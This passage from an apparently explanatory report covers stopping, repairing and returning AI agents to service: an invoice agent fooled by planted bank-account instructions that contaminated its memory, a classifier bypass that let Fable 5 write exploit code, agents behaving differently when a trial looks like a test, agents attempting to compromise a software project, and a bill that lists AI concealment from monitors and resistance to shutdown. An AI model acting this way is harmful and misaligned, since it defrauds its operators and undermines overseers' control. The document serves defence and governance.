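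| 4. Issue new, narrower credentials | A token that can pay only suppliers with confirmed bank details | Replace only what staff revoked |
| 5. Reconcile records | Compare the bank's records, the ledger and the agent's list of paid invoices | Still necessary |
| 6. Test | Replay old invoices, including some with planted instructions | Check that everything restarts properly |
| 7. Approve | A reviewer compares the evidence with written criteria | One authorised person is enough |
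| 8. Return in stages | Proposals, then small payments, then full limits | Skip |
| 9. Watch | Stop again if a preset condition occurs | Return to normal monitoring |

An alarm counts as false only once somebody has explained it, for example when the supplier's finance director confirms that the company did change banks. If staff have found nothing wrong but have not explained the alarm, they should follow the full procedure.

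### Cause, memory and records

A model can respond differently to the same text, so one replay proves little. Suppose the isolated copy makes the wrong payment in 6 of 20 replays before the repair and in none of 20 after it. If the repair had done nothing, the chance of 20 clean replays would be 0.7²⁰, or less than 0.1%. But if the fault had appeared in only 1 of the first 20 replays, an unrepaired agent would pass the next 20 about 36% of the time.

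If nobody finds the cause, the company can still turn the agent back on with a restriction that prevents the harm whatever the cause, such as requiring the phone call to the supplier. The restriction protects the company only against the harm it has already seen, so an agent with an unexplained fault should keep lower limits for longer.

Searching the memory for suspicious wording is unreliable, because a planted note that a supplier has a new account looks just like a true one. It is safer to restore a copy of the memory from before Monday's invoice arrived and add back only what staff can confirm elsewhere. If nobody knows when the contamination began, the agent should start with an empty memory. But the invoice agent's memory includes its list of paid invoices, and without the list it might pay them all again, so staff have to rebuild it from the bank's records. They also need to check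 the system prompt, the supplier database and the lists the sub-agents share, since the false account number may have spread to any of them.

Reconciling an agent's records matters even when the shutdown was a false alarm. If clerks pay 1,800 urgent invoices by hand during a three-day outage, an agent whose list lacks those payments could pay the invoices again, at a cost of 540,000.

### Who should approve the return

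The analyst who ordered the shutdown knows the evidence best and can judge whether the repair addresses it. But turning the agent back on quickly may make the shutdown look unnecessary, which gives the analyst a reason to delay. An analyst whom colleagues blame for the disruption may instead give in and reactivate the agent too early.

The accounts manager knows which suppliers are waiting and whether the agent's proposed payments make sense, but also has the strongest reason to hurry. Every extra day adds to the backlog the accounts department has to clear, while the loss from another fraud might come out of someone else's budget.

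An independent reviewer, such as an internal auditor, has neither problem but knows less about the agent. They may approve a tidy file without noticing that the tests left out the kind of invoice that caused the incident.

A sensible arrangement uses all three. The manager asks for the agent to be turned back on and explains what risk remains, the analyst confirms that the reason for the stop has gone, and the reviewer approves. In a small company, the reviewer could be an outside accountant. Any of them should be able to stop the agent again without asking the others. Involving all three would be excessive for a half-hour hold on one supplier's payments, which the accounts manager can lift after a phone call. Clerks would hesitate to place a hold if lifting it took three signatures.

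### When an agent can resume by itself

Automatic resumption saves time when false alarms are common, because nobody has to review each one. Without it, an agent that stopped at 2 a.m. because the bank's connection failed might stay idle needlessly until morning.

Waiting does not repair anything, which is also the objection to the half-open circuit breaker. Automatic resumption is therefore reasonable only if software can confirm by direct measurement that the cause of the stop has gone, as with a lost connection. The company should also limit how often an agent can resume automatically. If it has already done so twice in a day, a person should look at the third stop. A person should always decide whether to turn an agent back on after a shutdown or a suspected attack.

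### What a clean trial proves

Before anyone approves the return, the company will want to know how often the repaired agent still fails. The reasoning behind the tests of a substitute model gives a general formula. If the agent's true failure rate is *p*, the probability of *n* independent runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

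(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Wrong payments a day at that rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 | 1% | 60 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 6 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.6 |

300 clean runs support the claim that an agent's failure rate is below 1%, and 3,000 support "below 0.1%". An agent with a failure rate at or above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. This doesn't mean the claim has a 95% probability of being true, because that probability also depends on what the company knew beforehand, including that this agent has just failed.

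One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the company would need about 470 runs to support "below 1%". The company must not simply repeat a failed trial until one comes out clean, because an agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten 300-run trials.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the agent's future work. If the 300 invoices come from ten suppliers that each use only one layout, the company may learn little more from the trial than it would from ten runs, for which the bound is 26%.

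Rare triggers cause a similar problem. If 1% of invoices involve changed bank details, a trial of 300 will include about three of them. Three clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 63% on the kind of invoice that caused the incident. The company should collect or construct 300 such invoices and test them separately.

The agent may also face conditions that the trial didn't cover. A trial in March contains no year-end invoices, and the provider may update the model in April. An attacker can try different wordings until one works, so testing on ordinary invoices, however many, can't establish an upper limit on how often attacks will succeed. To test for attacks, the company needs people who try to break the agent, and even they may miss what a more patient attacker would find.

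The agent may also behave differently when its surroundings look like a test, for example because they include a dummy payment system, round amounts or a supplier called Test Ltd. These cues are part of the text the model responds to, so they can affect its behaviour even if it is not trying to deceive anyone. Using real invoices in a copy of the normal system makes the trial more realistic, but the best evidence comes from real work at low stakes.

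### Bringing the invoice agent back in stages

If the repaired agent has passed a replay of 3,000 old invoices and a separate set with changed bank details, the company could bring it back as follows.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Condition for moving on | Condition for stopping or going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | Read and match invoices and propose payments. It has no payment token | 3,000 proposals without a wrong account or a duplicate | One wrong account: return to step 1 |
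| Small payments | Pay amounts under 100 to unchanged accounts, at most 2 a minute. Clerks approve the rest | 3,000 payments that match the bank's records and draw no valid complaint | One wrong account: shutdown. One duplicate: back to proposals |
| Full limits | Pay all amounts at 12 a minute. Changed accounts still need a phone call | 30,000 payments without a wrong account, after which close monitoring ends | One wrong account: shutdown. Two duplicates in a day: back to small payments |

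The first stage takes one day if three clerks each spend 30 seconds on a proposal. They will miss some errors at that speed, so the manager should add a few deliberate errors to measure how many the clerks catch. If they catch 90% of these, the bound rises from 3/*n* to about 3.3/*n*.

At two payments a minute, the second stage takes three days. The agent can pay out less than 100,000 a day, and if staff compare its payments with the bank's records every 15 minutes, they can catch a mismatch after at most about 30 payments, worth less than 3,000. This comparison would not detect a fraudulent supplier whose details look correct, so the company should also confirm some payments by phone. Small payments are also little guide to how the agent would handle large ones. For example, an agent might misread "1.250" on a German invoice, which means 1,250, but this error would occur only on invoices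 above the limit. The company can use the clerks' decisions on larger invoices to check for such errors.

In the second stage, the company needs about five clerks to approve the remaining 5,000 invoices a day, compared with 75 without the agent. The third stage adds five days of close monitoring, for a total of nine working days. The company should start each stage on a morning when the analyst is on duty and the bank is open, rather than late on a Friday.

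### The return of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also came back in stages after Anthropic withdrew them in June 2026. Anthropic fixed a defect, the government checked the fix, and users regained access group by group. Perez notes that no law required this sequence, although a good law might have required something similar.

In the Amazon research that led to the government's order, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks for dangerous requests and answers. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, it tells the user and passes the request to the older Opus 4.8.

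If the technique still worked 1% of the time and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says, however, that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that its researchers consider both extraordinarily strong.

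The models returned in this order:

- **26 June:** Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed more than 100 US companies and government agencies to use Mythos 5 again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own, could use it too.
- **30 June:** The government lifted the export controls on both models.
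- **1 July:** Fable 5 became available worldwide through Anthropic's own services. Anthropic promised to restore it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as quickly as possible, and was still discussing access to Mythos 5 for its other partners with the government.

Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. This makes sense if the government was worried about who was using the models, because it could choose who used Mythos 5 but not who used Fable 5.

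The problem to be fixed remained in dispute. Anthropic had understood the order as a response to the bypass. But the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that, in the original order, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would deploy the models. Semafor also describes US concern that one of the partners with access to Mythos had close links to China. A list of approved organisations addresses both risks, while a classifier that blocks one technique does little about either.

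Anthropic also disputed that the bypass was serious. In its tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. The administration held that Anthropic had not responded seriously to the warnings, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The article also reports that it was unclear how the company had resolved the government's concerns. Without a published account of the government's evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether the order was justified or whether the repair met its purpose.

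Lutnick both imposed the controls and decided when to lift them. He based that decision partly on promises from Anthropic. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites a letter in which he explained that the company had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic also agreed to give the government early access to powerful new models, which Bove (2026) presents in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* as a way to avoid similar disruptions.

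The two sides had not agreed beforehand on what would justify another stop. In his June letter on Mythos 5, Lutnick reserved the right to change the terms if circumstances changed, and to change the list of approved organisations at any time. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that would score a bypass on four criteria: how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. If governments adopted such a scale, they could decide in advance what score would justify intervening. The Amazon technique would have scored low, based on Anthropic's account of it.

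Customers got back a somewhat different model. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares Fable 5's results on two sets of tasks before and after the withdrawal. On software engineering, its score fell by about 10 percentage points to 54.8%. Nearly all of the loss came from diagnosing faults from monitoring data, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. On professional-services tasks, the score hardly changed, at 43.3% compared with 43.6%. Anthropic had warned that the classifier would flag more harmless coding requests. it-daily's *False Positives* describes one case in which the system would check source code for unused lines only after switching to Opus.

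A company whose agent debugs software therefore had to test it again, while an invoice agent was probably less affected. Such tests can mislead if nobody checks which model answered. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* explains that in Anthropic's own applications, Opus 4.8 answered the flagged requests, and Claude Code recorded the switch only in a separate log entry. A flagged request sent through the developer interface was refused unless the customer had set up a fallback. A company could pass its agent based on another model's answers, or fail it for refusals that a fallback would have prevented.

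### The return of the Boeing 737 MAX

Returning the Boeing 737 MAX airliner to service took far longer and followed a more formal process. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded it on 13 March 2019, after two crashes, and lifted the order on 18 November 2020. *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again* (Levin, 2020) calls this the longest grounding of a jetliner in US history.

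In both crashes, a wrong reading from a single sensor led an automatic system called MCAS to repeatedly push the aircraft's nose down. The FAA (2020) identified seven problems that Boeing and others had to fix. The new software compares two sensors, acts only once each time it detects a steep angle, and always leaves the pilots enough control to counter it. Other changes covered pilot training and sensor calibration. The review also found an extremely unlikely failure in the flight control computers that would have required the pilots to react in time, and Boeing fixed it.

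Boeing had to satisfy several groups. It proposed the changes, and the FAA made every finding on whether the changes to MCAS met FAA rules, which took its staff more than 60,000 hours. A board of experts from NASA, the US Air Force, the FAA itself and elsewhere reviewed the proposals independently. None of them had played a part in the original certification. Aviation authorities in other countries made their own assessments.

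After the FAA lifted the grounding order, airlines still had to carry out the corrective work on each existing aircraft before it flew again, and complete the required maintenance and pilot training, according to the agency's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020). FAA staff would also inspect each newly built aircraft in person and approve each US airline's training programme, according to the agency's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020).

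Perez points out that the grounding order set no return date and did not require the accident investigations to finish first. The Ethiopian investigation was still open when the aircraft returned. The FAA required proof that the known risk had gone. This supports turning an agent back on before every question is answered, provided there is strong evidence that the repair works. However, the aviation magazine Flying reports that victims' families and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader criticised the FAA's review and its alleged closeness to Boeing. A reviewer's formal independence is not enough to persuade people that it is impartial.

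The comparison with an agent is imperfect. Engineers can specify the sensor readings that activate MCAS and test the software against them, but nobody can list every text that would make an invoice agent pay the wrong account, so the evidence that a repair has worked is more statistical. An approved aircraft design also stays the same until a change is approved, while a provider can alter an agent's model or classifier from one day to the next, and the agent's memory changes as it works. Approval for an agent should therefore name the versions of the model, harness and permission rules, and lapse when any of them changes significantly.

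The harm a failure could do also differs. An airline can't test a repair by carrying passengers at a tenth of the risk, but the invoice agent can start with payments under 100, most of which the company could recover or afford to lose. Twenty months of review would be absurd for this agent, but easier to justify for one that controlled a hospital's equipment, where even small trials on patients could do serious harm.

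### Stop orders that expire

Aviation law at least makes clear who can lift a grounding. Perez finds that no AI rule specifies who may authorise a return to service or on what evidence. He proposes that when a government agency orders infrastructure companies to halt an AI agent in an emergency, the order should

- give its reasons
- expire after a short period unless the agency shows again that the stop is necessary
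- set the conditions for resuming
- name who may certify that they are met.

Those affected could also have the order reviewed promptly. Perez does not name a certifier, which leaves open whether the agency that ordered the stop could certify that its own conditions had been met, as the Commerce Department in effect did in June. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act has neither a time limit nor conditions for resuming.

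If a suspension has an expiry date, the agency must renew it to keep it in force, so it can't leave a company waiting indefinitely by doing nothing. But a dangerous agent could return because an official missed a deadline. Renewal may also become a formality. After a US court blocked a six-month ban on deepwater drilling in 2010, the government withdrew it and issued another to the same effect. Requiring fresh evidence would help only if someone outside the agency checked it.

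A company can use the same four elements in its own stop orders, but it should set a review date rather than an end date. When a government order expires, the operator is free to resume but can still keep the agent off. If the company's own block expired, the agent might simply start again. The order for the invoice agent might specify that payments stopped on Thursday because of a false bank account, that the reviewer will examine the case on Monday at 9:00, and that the agent may begin making proposals once the repair has passed its tests. If nobody reviews the case on Monday, the agent stays off and the finance director has to deal with it.

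## What laws, standards and official guidance require

Few laws require the invoice company to plan its agent's shutdown or reactivation. Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and AI companies' own policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something. None of them fully specifies how the parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may operate again.

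| Binding instrument | Who has a duty or power to stop | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers, deployers, national authorities, the European Commission | High-risk systems in use, and the sale of systems and general-purpose models |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Developers, users and service providers, at a government agency's request | A system in use |
| Korea, Framework Act on AI | Companies, on a minister's order | A service that breaches the Act |
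| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | Developers, providers, state agencies | A system in use or on the market |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | Providers, regulators | Illegal content, or the whole service |
| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | Providers, regulators | The service |
| California, AI Transparency Act | Providers and their licensees | One licensee's use |

Only the EU Act, Korea's older act and Vietnam's law cover a system in operation. The others can be narrow. California's act, for example, requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has removed the system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

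China's 2026 measures contain a partial rule on preserving evidence. A provider that limits or stops a service because of a major security threat must store the relevant records.

Perez's survey left out laws, such as vehicle codes, on particular activities that happen to involve AI. A bank or carmaker may therefore have more duties than the survey covers.

### The EU AI Act's chain of duties

Suppose the invoice company operates in the EU and also uses an agent to screen job applicants. The AI Act classes this use of AI as high-risk, so several of its articles would govern how the agent is stopped.

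| Article | Who acts | When | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(e) | Provider | When designing the system | Include a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state" |
| 26(5) | Deployer | It has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights | Suspend use, and inform the authority and the provider or distributor |
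| 20(1) | Provider | It has reason to think the system breaches the Act | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately, and inform distributors and deployers |
| 79 | National authority | It finds that a system presents a risk and breaches the Act | Order a correction, withdrawal or recall, and act itself if the company does not |
| 82 | National authority | A high-risk system complies with the Act but is still dangerous | Require measures that remove the risk |
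| 83 | National authority | Required documents or markings remain missing | Restrict or ban the system, or ensure its recall or withdrawal |

If a recruiter notices that an AI agent screening job applications rejects nearly every applicant over 50, the company must suspend the agent and report the problem. If the company and the provider do nothing, the authority can order a correction but may allow up to 15 working days for it. At 500 applications a day, the agent could screen another 7,500 in that time.

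Perez points out that the Act sets the order in which the parties inform one another but not the order in which they act. It does not require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped, and it does not define a safe state. Authorities may not operate the built-in stop. They can act on a running system only through a recall, which the Act defines to include disabling the system's use.

The deployer's duty also depends on the deployer noticing the risk. The deployer usually can't inspect the model and relies on the provider's instructions. The recruiter in the example could see the pattern in the rejections, but detecting a subtler bias might require statistics that nobody at the company collects.

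A deployer can also legally become the provider. If a company uses a general office agent to screen job applicants, it has changed the system's purpose and takes on the provider's duties, including the duty to provide a stop button. Under amendments that the European Union adopted in 2026, the original provider must then disclose known limitations and failure modes and give the company targeted access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. A company should check for such a clause before using an agent for a new purpose.

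The amendments also divide supervision, which could delay stopping an AI system. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, now has sole authority over the provider when the same company developed both the model and the system, with exceptions such as critical infrastructure. The deployer usually remains under its national authority. If that authority suspects the provider of a breach, it can ask the AI Office to act, but the office has up to four months to say whether it will. Once the office orders a correction, it can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the provider's average daily income or turnover.

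### Which agents the Act covers, and from when

The duties in Articles 14, 20 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed uses. According to the National Law Review, these uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices and machinery, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new date as August 2028.

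The amended text in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* keeps the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, so the authorities' powers in Articles 79 to 83 have applied since then. These powers have limited effect on high-risk systems for now, because most of the rules the authorities would enforce do not yet apply.

Systems already in use when the high-risk rules begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly. If a company starts using a recruitment agent in November 2027, the law might not require the agent to have a stop button for years. The exemption may be short-lived for agents, because companies often replace the models and tools their agents use, and a large enough change would end it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

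The high-risk rules do not apply to the invoice agent, because the Act does not list paying suppliers as a high-risk use. Nor does it list ordinary coding, scheduling or customer service. The classification depends on how a model is used, so the same model would be high-risk if it ranked job applicants or assessed a person's creditworthiness.

An invoice agent at a water company would probably be exempt too. Water supply is critical infrastructure, but the high-risk category for critical infrastructure covers safety components. The amendments exclude AI that only improves efficiency or automates tasks unrelated to safety, provided its failure would not endanger anyone.

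An exempt agent can still lose its model, because Article 93 allows the Commission to require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

### Korea and Vietnam

Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The request can go to an organisation that only uses the technology, and the organisation must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the government can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function. Perez doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because it is spread across the central government and no dedicated body exists to exercise it.

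Korea's Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, lets a minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation. The power is therefore poorly suited to stopping an agent quickly.

Perez thinks Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibility for stopping AI systems more completely than any other national law. After a serious incident, developers and providers must repair, suspend or recall the system and notify the authority. Deployers must record the incident, report it promptly and help with the repair. State agencies can also require a suspension, a recall or a reassessment. The law does not specify what requirements a system must meet in a reassessment before it can be used again.

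### The kill function for trading algorithms

Since January 2018, Article 12 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has required investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality". A firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the trading venues it is connected to. It must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, trading desk or client, is responsible for each order. The regulation also requires firms to be able to shut down a trading system without creating disorderly trading conditions.

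Unlike the AI Act, this rule specifies what must stop and how far the stop must extend. It also gives control to the firm that runs the algorithm instead of relying on a supplier. It would have let Knight Capital's staff cancel outstanding orders without first finding the fault, but it would not have reversed completed trades.

The rule is easier to write for trading than for office work. An unexecuted order is well defined, and trading venues have a standard way to cancel it. An invoice agent's unfinished work may be spread across an email service, a database and a bank, some of which offer no way to cancel anything.

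The invoice company could still adopt the same standard for its payments. It would need one control that cancels every payment still in the bank's queue. It would also need records that link each payment to the sub-agent that made it.

### What NIST and ISO actually require

Companies that sell controls for agents often cite two documents as though these obliged their customers to have a kill switch. Neither does.

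The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under item MANAGE 2.4, organisations should have mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or results are inconsistent with their intended use, and should assign responsibility for doing so.

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. Auditors can certify a company against it, but according to Perez, its text on stopping AI systems is only guidance, in an annex. The annex suggests that a plan for handling failures include ways to roll back a system and turn off features. A certificate is therefore weak evidence that a company can reliably stop a particular agent.

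Either document can become binding if a company promises in a contract to follow it. A buyer who is told that a product is necessary for "NIST compliance" should ask which contract or law requires it. The advice is sensible even when it isn't binding. Many respondents to the ISACA poll could not have shown that their organisation met MANAGE 2.4.

AI companies' own policies give deployers little to rely on. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have frameworks for delaying or withholding the development or release of dangerous models, but Perez finds nothing in them about stopping a model already in use. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard is more practical because it requires the company's developers to describe how they would roll a system back or turn features off, and how long each would take to reach every endpoint. A deployer could ask any supplier for those times.

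### What official guidance recommends

The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies give more practical advice than most of the statutes, although it binds nobody. Their recommendations cover the time before, during and after a stop:

- **Stopping:** People should be able to interrupt an agent during a task. Automatic rules should restrict its permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and limits on its use of resources should interrupt tasks that run too long.
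- **Falling back:** An agent should stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default. If only some of its functions fail, it should keep the others working.
- **Recovering:** Organisations should keep earlier versions so that they can return to known good behaviour. They should also test their procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from an attack on an agent.
- **Keeping evidence:** Agents should have no write access to logs, and a person should review any request to delete them.

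The two recommendations on falling back can conflict. If the invoice agent's duplicate check fails, the agent could stop completely or carry on without the check. It is better to stop payments but let the agent keep reading invoices. The agencies give no general rule, so the company has to work this out for each function.

They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The invoice agent's work is hard to call low-risk, since it pays out about 1.8 million a day (6,000 payments averaging 300). A company that followed the advice strictly would let the agent only propose payments and have six clerks approve them. Many companies will decide that this costs too much, but they should recognise that they are departing from the advice.

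The guidance sets no maximum time for a stop to take effect and no test that a compromised agent must pass before it returns to service. It recommends giving agents more autonomy in stages and withdrawing it after failures.

The UK's NCSC, one of the six agencies, published its interim advice on 20 August 2026. The advice goes further than the joint guidance by including the agent's network access and its link to the model in a shutdown.

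Recent incidents prompted the NCSC to publish advice in August, before its formal guidance was ready. CIR Magazine reports that a government-backed safety assessment in July found 19 instances, across ten evaluation runs, of agents acting on real people or organisations. In the most serious, an agent tried to compromise an open-source software project. The attempt failed, and the researchers found no evidence of real harm. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the formal guidance will eventually replace the August advice, so companies that copy the current wording into their contracts will probably have to revise them.

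Singapore published its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026 and updated it in May. It advises organisations to limit what an agent can do and access before they deploy it, and to decide which actions need a person's approval.

After an accident, a court or regulator judging whether a company took reasonable care may compare the company's conduct with what official agencies had recommended, even if the guidance was voluntary.

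### The proposed AI Kill Switch Act

The United States has no federal law designed for stopping an AI system, so the government used an export control against Anthropic's models in June 2026. California requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents, and New York will from January 2027. Neither law gives the office that receives the reports the power to stop a model.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill numbered H.R. 9917, would create such a power at federal level. It would cover a company that meets three conditions:

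- It operates a covered AI system, or a product that incorporates one.
- It offers the technology to others, for example as an online service.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least 500 million dollars from the technology in the previous calendar year.

A system is covered if it was developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at market prices. The invoice company would not be covered, because it uses its agent only for its own work. A large software company that sells a product built on somebody else's model might be covered. The Department of Homeland Security could change these definitions every year.

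Each covered company would have to be able to take four measures:

1. Stop inference, which means running the model to produce output.
2. End users' access to the technology.
3. Suspend access for one account, user or pattern of use.
4. Shut the technology down.

When it writes the detailed rules, the department would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as throttling the system or disabling one of its capabilities.

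The bill would allow the Secretary of Homeland Security to order a company to act after determining that a covered incident had occurred. It lists four kinds of incident: interference with a lawful instruction to shut down, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, a loss of control, and unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The company would have to preserve the model and its operating data, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order, which the department would then verify. Violations of these emergency provisions could cost up to $20 million a day.

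The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not decide within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The bill would give no such right to businesses whose agents had stopped working. It also sets no end date for the order and no conditions for resuming service.

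The bill's definition of an incident includes loss of control, which covers an AI system acting against its operator's instructions in a "high-stakes context". That might describe the deletion of PocketOS's database. But the bill excludes anything that happens within structured testing, so lawyers could argue about whether it would cover the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test. The sponsors' draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed that attack, so they did not write the bill in response to it.

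### The case for and against the bill

The office of Congressman Lieu, the bill's main sponsor, argues that a graduated response would let the government match its measures to the severity of an incident. The June withdrawal supports this argument, because an order to suspend particular accounts or one pattern of use might have addressed the government's concern without cutting off every customer. Perez notes that the bill is the first US proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation, and the only one to require preservation of the model and its data.

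The main objection to shutdown orders is that they could harm organisations that depend on the model. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports concern about business continuity. If a provider shut down a widely used model, hospitals, banks and utilities could all lose their agents at once, including agents that had caused no problems.

The bill deals with this risk only partly. The department would have to consider possible disruption to critical infrastructure when it wrote the rules on shutdown capability. When it issued an order, the action would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, but the bill does not mention the harm that the stop itself could cause. Users would hear about the order only after the government had issued it. A requirement to weigh both harms, and to give critical services time to switch where the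 danger allows, would answer much of the objection.

A provider's shutdown would also leave its customers' harnesses running. Perez points out that the bill does not cover servers, processors or the power supply, and that it does not set the order for applying its four measures.

Two California bills, neither of which became law, covered points missing from the federal bill. S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to consider the disruption that their own shutdown could cause to critical infrastructure. The PAUSE Act, a 2026 bill about companion chatbots, would have required a chatbot to go silent after a user's second credible expression of crisis within 72 hours and to restart only after a human moderator had reviewed the case.

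In early October 2026, H.R. 9917 was still with the House subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection and had one cosponsor, Representative Moran. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.
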